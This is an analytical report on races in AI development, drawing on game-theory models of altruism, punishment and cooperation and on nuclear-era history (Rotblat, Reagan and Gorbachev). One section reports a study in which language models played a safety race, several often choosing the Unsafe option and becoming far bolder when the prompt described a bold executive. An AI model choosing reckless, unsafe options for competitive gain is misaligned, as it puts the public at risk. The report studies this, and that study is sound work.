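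Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this explains why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. Suppose three members of a group each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they will each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. Contributions fall even though three of the four are willing to cooperate, because the average each of them matches includes the free rider. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that free riding will be pervasive among anonymous players even when most are conditional cooperators.

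The copying in the race experiment looks similar. Fernández Domingos and Han compare it to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If people who run AI companies behave like this, most of them could sincerely want a slower race and would slow down if the others did, but they would still speed up after any rival who did not. This fits the employees' 2026 statement about pacing. It also means replacing a selfish leader with a conditional cooperator helps only if the new leader has reason to expect restraint from the others.

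### Loyalty to one's own side

Participants in these experiments mostly played for themselves, while leaders of companies and countries act for a group. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied conflicts between groups with a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, two groups of three people compete, and each person has a token worth 2 points if they keep it. Anyone who contributes their token gives 1 point to each member of their own group, including themselves, and takes 1 point from each member of the other group.

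A contributor loses 1 point, their two colleagues gain 2 in total and their three rivals lose 3 in total. Selfish people therefore keep their tokens, and there is no conflict. People who care equally about all six also keep their tokens, because each contribution lowers the total for all six by 2 points. People who value their colleagues' points as much as their own, but ignore their rivals, all contribute, and all six end up with nothing instead of 2 points each. Only these people start the contest, though their self-sacrifice might make their motives look the best.

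In this game, people can help their own group only by hurting the other one. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) tested which of the two people want by adding an option that helped the contributor's group just as much but did not harm the rivals. Participants put almost all of their contributions there. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to the harmless option but no more to the harmful one. The harmless option also reduces conflict when the same two groups meet repeatedly.

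Most of the fighting in such games seems to come from loyalty rather than hatred, which is encouraging because loyal people will help in a harmless way if they can. But there may be no harmless way to help in the AI race. An engineer who makes her company's model more capable helps her colleagues partly by putting the company further ahead of its rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to hurry. Safety research that every company can use comes closer to being harmless. However, experiments have also found that hostility plays a larger part when people can hurt another group by withholding help, especially if there is already a lot of enmity between the groups. Bitter rivals might therefore refuse to share safety research even if they would lose nothing by sharing it.

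Weisel and Zultan found that people contributed to a conflict when they thought their group was under threat, but held back when they thought they personally were. If the same is true of AI, a politician who describes a foreign AI programme as a threat to the nation will get patriotic engineers to work harder. Trust may also help less in this setting, since a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange found that it predicts cooperation less strongly between groups than between individuals.

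### The same race with AI players

Companies and governments may come to delegate some of these decisions to AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Each model ran both companies in a pair.

The models differed from one another far more than the three groups of people had. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. Individual people varied much more than separate runs of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns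 of play. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while nearly all the games played by the two Claude models followed one of two patterns.

Claude Opus 5 responded to the incentives much more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when the risk was high. This is also the most profitable strategy for two players who are certain to act alike, because two who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, and far less when it is 90 per cent (see the table of earnings). A model that plays against a copy of itself may not need the trust that a conditional cooperator needs, although the study does not show that Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way.

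Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very bold. Replacing the most cautious version with the boldest raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The equivalent measure for people, their choice of gamble, had almost no correlation with how they played.

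Pham and colleagues warn against treating the models' choices as carefully reasoned strategy. They tested how well one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and depended on which letter stood for which choice. They did not run the same test on the seven models in the main comparison, most of which are small and cheap. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

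If a company let a model like these decide how much care to take, one sentence in a prompt could give it better motives, which is much easier than changing a person's. But somebody in the company would have to write that sentence, and would face the same rival and prize. In the two-player races, each model played only against itself, so the cautious ones never faced a bold opponent. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a company whose model always chose Safe would earn about 5 points against one whose model always chose Unsafe, and could raise that to 27 by rewriting its prompt.

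## What happens when only part of a population becomes more altruistic

If people could improve their own motives, some would do it before others, and the rest might copy them or take advantage of them. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated a society in which people can choose their own social preferences, perhaps by taking drugs.

### People who choose their own motives

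Each of the 100 simulated people gives one weight to their own benefit and another to their partner's, and either weight can be negative. A "sadomasochist" wants both players to lose. In each of 5,000 periods, everyone plays ten games with partners chosen at random. The payoffs are usually random, so only some games have an outcome that suits both players. Players know each other's weights and play an equilibrium of the game with those weights applied to the payoffs.

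At the end of each period, each person compares their satisfaction with someone else's and, if the other person is more satisfied, moves their weights part of the way towards that person's. Satisfaction depends on a person's own weights, so an altruist is satisfied when the partner does well. Each person's weights also have a 1 per cent chance of changing at random.

The population ends up either mostly prosocial or mostly sadomasochistic. Both states are stable because everybody in them wants the same outcome for both players. A population of competitors is not stable, since one competitor's success disappoints the other.

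The result changes if Sandberg and Fabiano remove the poorest people in each period and replace them with typical people. When they remove the poorest 5 per cent, the sadomasochistic state almost always collapses and the prosocial one survives. When they remove only about 1 per cent, the population becomes a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic people. They suspect the realistic figure is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent. In that case, they would expect no single stable outcome unless the available drugs could only make people more prosocial or more individualistic.

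When everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma, the population swings between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Prosocial people can spread among individualists, and individualists can then exploit them. Behaviour changes quickly once the number of credible cooperators passes a threshold. People who have adapted to an uncooperative society can become less satisfied as cooperation spreads, although they earn more. A uniformly kind population cooperates reliably, but it is vulnerable to uncooperative outsiders because it has no subgroup that resists them.

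Critics of moral enhancement object that it changes individuals, while the problems it is meant to solve are political and social. Sandberg and Fabiano reply by modelling a whole society, where individual changes spread and have effects that nobody chose. They add that small shifts in average prosociality could matter a great deal, since differences in trust between societies already do. This is a good answer to the claim that individual motives have no large-scale effects, but it does less to show that better motives would solve a structural problem. They acknowledge that social dilemmas remain when people can choose what satisfies them.

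The simulation also gives prosocial players two advantages that a careful AI company may lack. Prosocial pairs do well in random games, so they are rarely removed for being poor. And because players can see each other's weights, others treat an individualist better when he becomes more prosocial. Sandberg and Fabiano find that this makes the change worthwhile even for someone who is purely self-interested. An AI company's rivals cannot see its motives so clearly.

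Sandberg and Fabiano also leave out competition between groups. They cite evidence that groups whose members cooperate most with each other tend to cooperate least with other groups. Based on a model by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, they also think that people who were kind to everyone would lose to groups that were kind only to their own members.

### When careful developers earn less

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of AI developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. Two developers at a time race through W rounds, and each chooses to play Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe costs nothing extra and proceeds at speed s. In each round they share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability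 p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

With a safety cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and an Unsafe speed of 1.5, a developer earns the following in one round, leaving out the prize and the disaster:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays Safe** | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **Developer plays Unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment earned these same amounts in each round. Whatever the rival does, a developer who plays Safe gives up 1.4 and adds only 0.4 to the rival's earnings. The remaining 1 pays for safety, so neither developer receives it. A developer would therefore need an altruism weight of 1.4/0.4 = 3.5 to prefer Safe, but the highest possible weight is 1.

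Adding the prize does not change this unless playing Unsafe also risks a disaster that destroys the prize. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. With no risk, a developer would need to put a weight of about 2 on its rival's payoff to play Safe against a Safe rival, and just over 1 against an Unsafe one. With a 60 per cent risk, two Safe developers each average 51 per round and two Unsafe ones each average 31. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe one averages 0.6 and the Unsafe one 61. A weight of 0.2 is then enough to favour Safe against a Safe rival, but it still takes a weight of about 1 against an Unsafe one.

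In short races like this one, where the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, Han and colleagues find that when p is above 1 − 1/s (0.33 in the example), developers do better if all play Safe than if all play Unsafe. But copying leads the population to Safe only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between these two values, in what they call the dilemma zone, developers drift into a race that leaves them all worse off.

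The table applies the same payoffs to a large population in which some developers always play Safe out of conscience and the others copy whoever earns most. It assumes that any two developers are equally likely to race each other.

| Risk of disaster | Unsafe earns against a Safe rival | Safe developers earn more if their share of the population is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 61 | no share is enough |
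| 0.7 | 46 | 81 per cent |
| 0.8 | 30 | 42 per cent |
| 0.9 | 15 | 17 per cent |

At a risk of 0.6, even if nine in ten developers became conscientious, the tenth would earn more than they did, and developers who imitate the most successful would imitate the tenth. Better motives then make the race safer only while the conscientious developers accept earning less. At a risk of 0.8 or 0.9, a large enough minority of conscientious developers can make it profitable for the others to be careful too.

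Conditional cooperators do not help in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers that play Safe in the first round and then copy the rival's last move. A rival that starts with Unsafe gains a lead that copying cannot close and takes the whole prize. Adding developers to each race makes the dilemma zone larger, because the race is more likely to include at least one reckless developer.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to the earnings per round, and Safe developers and conditional cooperators take over the population when the risk of disaster is substantial. Sometimes they take over even when the risk is low and the developers would all earn more by playing Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in those cases. But their measure of social welfare is the developers' average earnings, which leaves out any harm to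 the public. They did test disasters that harm all the racers, and the boundaries in short races stayed the same.

The results also depend on which strategies the model includes. In the version that Fernández Domingos and Han applied to their experiment, some developers start with Unsafe and then copy their rival. Pham and colleagues report that the most common strategy in that version is always playing Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting with Unsafe and then copying at 60 per cent, and starting with Safe and then copying at 90 per cent. So conditional cooperation can spread in a race as short as the experimental one, but only when the maximum risk is very high.

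A broader weakness is that most of these models assume the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI development need not be winner-takes-all if companies share safety benchmarks, jointly test each other's systems or agree to share very large profits.

### Influential developers who play Safe

In Han and colleagues' model, any developer can race any other, but real companies compete in some markets and not in others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on a network, where developers race against and copy only those they are linked to. If everyone has four neighbours, as on a grid, the results hardly change. But if a few developers, called hubs, have many links and most have few, Unsafe play becomes much less common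 in short races.

A likely reason is that a hub earns more than its neighbours simply by taking part in more races, so its neighbours copy it. A reckless hub therefore races against reckless rivals, which lowers its own payoff. With a disaster risk of 0.5, it averages about 38 per round from each race, compared with about 51 for a Safe hub whose neighbours have copied it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then add "safety zealots", developers that always play Safe no matter what they earn, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In short races where joint Safe play would be best, turning the hubs into zealots sharply reduces Unsafe play across the population. Adding zealots with fewer links helps less, and the benefit soon levels off. In long races, a single zealot in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, is usually enough to make everyone play Safe, even where the risk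 is so low that the developers would earn more by playing Unsafe.

This is the best case in these models for changing the motives of a small minority, but it rests on assumptions that favour the minority. The effect of the hubs almost disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, which might be appropriate if each additional market cost money to enter. In the model, a zealot also never goes bankrupt or loses its investors, and it keeps its links however many races it loses. Its neighbours copy it only because its total earnings compare well with theirs. If a leading AI company slowed down and lost customers, its rivals would have little reason to copy it.

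### Altruists who do not retaliate

The developers in these models can also hold each other back by threatening to retaliate, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Altruism can weaken such threats. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argued that altruists are easy to exploit and may have trouble enforcing agreements, because they are extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal.

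Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, work this out for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a grim trigger, the threat to defect for ever after a single betrayal. The threat works if players care enough about the future, which Alger and Weibull measure by a discount factor, the value of the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It must also be credible, meaning that the players would want to carry it out when the time came. For the two sets of payoffs used earlier, their formulas give the lowest discount factor at which two equally altruistic players can keep cooperating:

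| Altruism weight of both players | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | the threat is not credible | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

A little altruism helps under both sets of payoffs because it makes betrayal less tempting. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who put a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 on the other's payoff are in a game of chicken. They would give way if betrayed, and their rival knows this, so it has no reason to fear retaliation. Players with a weight above 2/3 prefer to restrain themselves even without that threat. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, being left behind is bad enough that even kind players would race after a betrayal, so the threat stays credible and altruism never does harm.

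In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people repeatedly share goods, and each can be modest or greedy. If selfish people fall out, both become so greedy that they are left with very little, so they have a strong reason not to fall out. People who care slightly about each other would be less greedy after falling out, so they have less reason to avoid it. In Alger and Weibull's restatement, selfish people can keep cooperating if the discount factor is at least 0.25. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/9, the minimum in their formula rises to about 0.33.

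Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, models two people who exchange favours and shows that the effect of altruism depends on how much effort favours take. If small favours take almost no effort, altruists keep doing them even after a betrayal. This weakens the punishment, and cooperation can be hardest at a middling level of altruism. If the effort is proportional to the square of the favour's size, altruism always makes cooperation easier. Nakao also cites a study of group lending in Thailand, where altruism among borrowers was associated with lower repayment.

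Povey (2010) notes in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* that a fine hurts an altruist less if the money goes to other people, because the altruist is glad they get it. An altruistic AI company might therefore worry less than a selfish one about forfeiting money to a good cause, but it would also need less deterring.

### Fewer punishers, more free riders

Retaliation between two players hurts them both. In larger groups, people can also punish a particular free rider, for example by criticising them or excluding them from deals. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a group whose members choose how much to contribute to a common project, from 0 to 1, and then how much to punish each other. Each member has a level of altruism towards everyone and a level of reciprocity, which makes them value the payoffs of people who contribute more than half and want to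 reduce the payoffs of people who contribute less.

Altruism makes people contribute more, but it also makes them less willing to punish free riders. Over some range the second effect is stronger. Members then contribute just enough to avoid punishment, and the more altruistic the group is, the less they need to contribute. That amount is (v − a)/(2v), where v is reciprocity and a is altruism.

Take a group of ten in which each unit that anyone contributes is worth 0.2 to every member, and reciprocity is 0.5. The formulas then give these results:

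| Altruism | Contribution | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| close to 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

At an altruism level of 0.3, members contribute only as much as they would out of self-interest without punishment. Even at a level close to 1, they do worse than a group with no altruism whose members are ready to punish.

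This result depends partly on how Hwang and Bowles define altruism. They divide each person's concern among the rest of the group, so a level of 1 means giving each of the nine others a weight of only 1/9. If members gave each other a weight above 1/6, which is outside the range Hwang and Bowles allow, the same formula would put contributions above 0.5 again. The harm comes from moderate concern, which is strong enough to stop people from punishing but too weak to make them contribute much.

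Hwang and Bowles also study a group in which some members are altruistic and reciprocal and the others are selfish. Only the altruistic members punish, and the selfish members contribute more to avoid punishment. If the punishers become kinder, the selfish members contribute less, even though their own motives haven't changed. Increasing the share of punishers widens the range in which this happens.

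Some direct evidence links kindness to reluctance to punish. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent slightly less on punishing low contributors, by 0.13 standard deviations. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more to a common project also punished significantly less, once researchers controlled for how little the target had contributed.

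A similar problem can arise if nobody becomes kinder but the mix of people changes. Suppose most people in a group contribute and also punish free riders. Unconditional altruists, who contribute but never punish, can do better than the punishers because they benefit from the same cooperation without giving up anything to enforce it. If others copy the altruists, they replace the punishers, and free riders can then exploit the altruists and take over. Hwang and Bowles conclude that cooperation in such a population would last longer if being an unconditional altruist reduced a person's payoff.

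Suppose, for example, that an AI company tells its rivals it will slow its work only as long as they do. If its leaders are known to think that resuming the race would be a disaster for the public, rivals may doubt that they would ever resume it. Leaders who cared less about the public would make the threat more believable. But a believable threat doesn't help the public if the company ends up carrying it out, and a selfish company might not have offered to slow down in the first place.

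### When altruism does help

The result for the repeated game is weaker than it looks, because Alger and Weibull consider only one threat, that both players will race for ever after a betrayal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an altruism weight of 1/2, players could instead agree that after a betrayal the betrayer must hold back while the victim races. Both would want to stick to this, since in chicken each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. Measured by their altruistic preferences, the players get 4.5 each per round while they cooperate, and a betrayer gets 5 once and 2.5 in every later round. Betrayal is therefore unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.2, compared with 0.5 for selfish players who threaten to race for ever. Altruists can enforce an agreement if they choose a suitable punishment, though they have to agree about who broke it.

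Hwang and Bowles also discuss several limits on their result. Altruism could make people angrier at free riders on behalf of the people they harm, which might offset the reluctance to punish. People who punish to change a free rider's behaviour, rather than out of anger, might punish more if they care about those who would benefit. Altruism does no harm if the group rewards contributors instead of punishing free riders. And the group would not need punishment if a government could pay everyone the right subsidy for contributing. Similarly, a regulator that fined reckless AI companies would remove the need for their rivals to threaten them.

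People who cooperate when their partner does can also sustain cooperation with each other. In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) asked participants whether they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if their partner did, and classified those who would as prosocial and those who would defect as selfish. They then grouped participants by type and had them play the game repeatedly, with a 60 per cent chance of another round each time. Selfish players would need a 67 per cent chance to sustain cooperation by threats. Prosocial groups cooperated 72 per cent of the time and selfish groups 18 per cent.

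The gap was almost as large when Kölle and colleagues did not tell participants how they had formed the groups, with prosocial groups cooperating 68 per cent of the time and selfish ones 22 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, selfish groups cooperated 40 per cent of the time and prosocial ones 85 per cent. Changing the incentives and changing the people both raised cooperation, but changing the people raised it more. However, these prosocial people played only with others like themselves. Kölle and colleagues warn that conditional cooperators may not cooperate if they expect others to defect. They suggest this is why earlier studies, which did not sort people into groups, found little connection between altruism and cooperation in repeated games.

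A minority might also do more good if its members were moved by duty instead of sympathy. Alger and Weibull compare altruists with "moralists", who give some weight to what they themselves would earn if everyone acted as they do. Suppose a whole population follows a bad convention, another convention would be four times as good, and each is useful only if others follow it too. No altruist will switch alone, however altruistic, because switching alone helps nobody. A moralist will switch alone if that weight is above 1/4. Once a fifth of the population has switched, even purely selfish people gain by switching, so if moralists make up 20 per cent of the population, they can bring over the rest.

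An AI race is harder to tip than a convention, because a reckless developer gains from other developers' restraint. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a moralist whose moral weight is above 2/3 will show restraint whatever the rival does, but selfish developers will race no matter how many moralists there are. Moralists can lead the others to show restraint only if the others also care somewhat about their rivals, and the more they care, the fewer moralists it takes.

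## Individuals who changed course in the nuclear arms race

The moralists in these models hold back even if nobody joins them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did something similar in a real race when he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, in December 1944. He thought there was no longer a reason to build a bomb. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

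### Joining and leaving the Manhattan Project

In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that he realised in early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and put the idea aside. That August he asked his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein left the decision to him but said he would not do it himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat concluded that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He started work in Liverpool under James Chadwick and followed him to the Manhattan Project laboratory at Los Alamos in January 1944.

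Rotblat joined only because he feared a German bomb, though Germany turned out not to be close to having one. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, calls this fear "the main motivation" of the scientists who started the American effort. The saviour premium in Tan's model comes from the same kind of reasoning. A physicist who cared less about what Hitler might do would have had less reason to build a bomb, so Rotblat's conscience drew him into the race in 1939.

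His doubts grew during 1944. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In a 1985 article, which the museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. (By 1989 he remembered Groves calling this only one of the purposes.) The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West. In October Chadwick told him that, according to Allied intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave the project.

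The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

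### Why his colleagues stayed

Many other scientists had joined mainly because of Germany, and almost all of them carried on. They most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the theory worked, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists were a minority, and that most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

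This is one man's impression, published 40 years later, and he could not discuss the question with his colleagues once he announced he was leaving. He also knew more than most of them about Germany's progress. Sherwin pointed out in the 1989 interview that an Allied mission did not establish how little the Germans had achieved until December 1944, and that Los Alamos heard about it much later. But everybody knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and the work continued.

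The scientists who feared for their careers faced a collective action problem, since leaving would have been easier if others had left too. Some may have been conditional cooperators, who would have followed a colleague's example, but they had no chance to because the authorities had hidden Rotblat's reasons from them.

Franck and his colleagues stayed on the project and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States revealed its weapon, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They argued that all the great powers would dread nuclear war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a treaty. They were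 describing what this report calls an assurance game. To build that trust, they proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan.

Franck and colleagues also made an argument for officials who thought a treaty was hopeless. If a race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible, so that the country had time to build a larger lead. Other countries would join more slowly if they did not know for certain that a bomb worked. An official who cared only about American power could have accepted this argument.

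Neither argument succeeded. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already decided on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and reaffirmed that there was no alternative. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. Military censors inked out parts of the report, even in the copy now in the National Archives.

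Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb about seven months after he sailed. Nobody knows whether it delayed the work at all, but the other scientists could do without him. Leaving did change what he did with the rest of his life. He moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed nuclear disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Still, he did not think good character was enough. In 1985 he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon ideas of morality once a war starts. He thought the most important thing was to prevent such situations.

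### Two leaders who feared nuclear war

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had far more power over the nuclear race than any physicist. Reagan, who became US president in 1981, greatly increased military spending, but he also hated nuclear weapons. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) describes Reagan's horror at learning that he might have six minutes to decide whether to launch them. After three years in office, Reagan wrote in his diary that he was surprised that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of America.

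Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and in January 1986 proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that collects declassified documents, the Soviet officials who drafted the plan thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, which would be good propaganda. If the Americans did accept, they thought, the Soviet Union would benefit from its advantage in conventional weapons. But Gorbachev meant the offer seriously, and by adopting the plan he trapped his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

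Many of Reagan's officials dismissed the plan as propaganda. The people who drafted it did intend it that way, but Gorbachev was serious about it. Reagan's first response was to ask why they should wait until 2000. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, thought Gorbachev's aim was to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, objected that abolition would undermine deterrence.

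### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

The two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records their last session. They had already agreed to halve their strategic weapons (long-range missiles and bombers) in five years, and were discussing what to eliminate in the following five. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state, said, "Let's do it."

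The talks then broke down over SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan would accept only the limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, an existing agreement on missile defences that his government thought allowed testing outside laboratories. He finally asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, and they left without an agreement.

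Both men wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but each feared what the other country might do on the way there. Reagan saw SDI as insurance in case someone rebuilt nuclear missiles, and offered to share it. Gorbachev feared that a country with a shield could attack one that was giving up its missiles. He did not believe the offer to share, since the Americans would not even share milking machines. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) quotes a Soviet negotiator, Georgy Arbatov, as saying that the American proposal required "an exceptional level of trust". Both leaders also had critics at home. Reagan said that giving way would hurt him badly there, and Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool.

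The Reykjavik summit may not have come as close to an agreement as it seems. Savranskaya and Blanton found that Gorbachev had moved much closer to Reagan's position by 30 October, but by then the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan. The US military objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require far more spending on conventional forces. In February 1987, members of a visiting American delegation that included Henry Kissinger told the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeev, that Congress would never have ratified such a deal.

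That month the Soviet leadership dropped its demand to settle every issue together, and the two sides concentrated on missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles in that range. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 new Oka missiles, which Soviet experts said had a range of only 400 kilometres. Many Soviet officers resented losing them, but the military supported the treaty as a whole, because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

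The treaty let each side inspect sites on the other's territory. The Americans had proposed inspections at any time and place, and were surprised when the Soviet side accepted and offered to go further. Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, thought this willingness came to symbolize a new trust between the two countries, which made further agreements possible. Inspections can therefore build trust as well as substitute for it, because accepting them is evidence of good faith. The treaty was also less risky than the Reykjavik deal would have been, because both countries kept their long-range missiles and neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated. It lasted until August 2019, after the United States had announced its withdrawal.

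### Convictions or economic strain?

Historians disagree about how much the leaders' convictions mattered. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the race. In the early 1980s, it spent about 40 per cent of its budget and 15 to 20 per cent of its economic output on the military, at least four times the American share. It was also falling behind in electronics, producing 51,000 personal computers in 1987 while the United States produced more than 8 million. A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, that another round of the race would be "beyond our capabilities".

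Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from Soviet officials who did not share Gorbachev's ideals. Dmitry Yazov, his defence minister, joined the attempted coup against him in 1991, yet later said that the country had lacked the power to oppose NATO and had to find an alternative to the arms race. Akhromeev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the economy could no longer support a military confrontation. Igor Belousov, who oversaw military industry, was willing to accept a two-to-one disadvantage in a treaty on long-range weapons. These men held very different convictions from Gorbachev but faced the same economic pressures, and they mostly agreed with him that the country had to cut back. This strongly supports a structural explanation of the general direction of Soviet policy. The officials were speaking or writing with hindsight, but Brooks and Wohlforth point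 out that people who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had every reason to claim that the country could have carried on.

The structural explanation explains the details less well. Hardliners opposed particular concessions, such as giving up the Oka missiles, and Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim to explain every bargaining position. Gorbachev's predecessors knew the economy was declining. They stopped the growth in military spending and ruled out sending troops into Poland, but did not go nearly as far as he did. Brooks and Wohlforth think leaders naturally take time to respond to a decline, but the delay could equally be a sign that the response depended on who was in charge.

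Leffler gives more weight to the leaders. He points out that American strength and Soviet economic weakness had existed earlier in the Cold War without ending it. He calls Gorbachev the main human agent of the change and Reagan his "minor, yet indispensable partner", who reassured Gorbachev that the Soviet Union would be secure while he reformed it. Other historians, including Hal Brands and John Gaddis, credit Reagan's strategy of pressure, which they trace to directives from 1982 and 1983. Leffler doubts that pressure was decisive. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's closest aide, thought that the American military build-up had perhaps played no role in Soviet decisions, although Leffler admits that many other Soviet officials said that SDI had mattered. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that the change needed both the leaders and wider economic and social forces.

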